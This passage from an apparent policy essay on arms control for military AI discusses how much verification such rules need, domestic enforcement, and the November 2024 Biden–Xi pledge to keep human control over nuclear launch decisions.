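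How much verification a rule needs depends on what a state would gain by breaking it. A state gives up little by accepting a clause that requires trained operators, because a force that ignores it will shoot down more of its own aircraft. A clause restating existing law takes away no lawful option. One-sided restraint is most dangerous when obeying a new rule means losing lives or territory, as with compulsory human approval under heavy jamming. The sceptics are largely right about such a rule, which would need strong verification or an exception for cases where approval is impossible. But forces jam each other's drones all the time, so the exception could easily apply too often for the rule to have much effect.

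People inside a country can invoke a rule even if foreigners can't check compliance with it. A legislator can ask why the army has no results on its reviewers' performance, a lawyer can refuse to sign off, and a supplier can write the rule into a contract. This helps least where officials have little freedom to object, and those are the countries sceptics worry about most.

### A pledge about nuclear weapons

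On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was the new element.

The statement did not define human control and provided for no verification, such as declarations, visits or exchange of data. Both countries could comply with its wording while software detected incoming missiles, estimated their number and recommended a response. A missile launched from a distant continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a leader might have ten minutes or less of that time to decide. A president who approved the only option on the screen would not break the pledge, but would be in much the same position as the officer with 20 seconds for each target.

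A state would almost certainly refuse to let another inspect its launch systems. To confirm that a person must authorise a launch, foreign experts would have to study the systems that carry the order, and that knowledge would help their government block the order or strike first.

The pledge may hold anyway, because both governments have strong reasons of their own to keep it. A machine that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on the country that owned it, and leaders rarely want to hand over their most important power. So even if no machine ever launches a nuclear weapon, that will be weak evidence that the pledge made a difference. The two countries could make the pledge more informative by telling each other which steps between a warning and a launch they leave to software, and at which steps a person can refuse.
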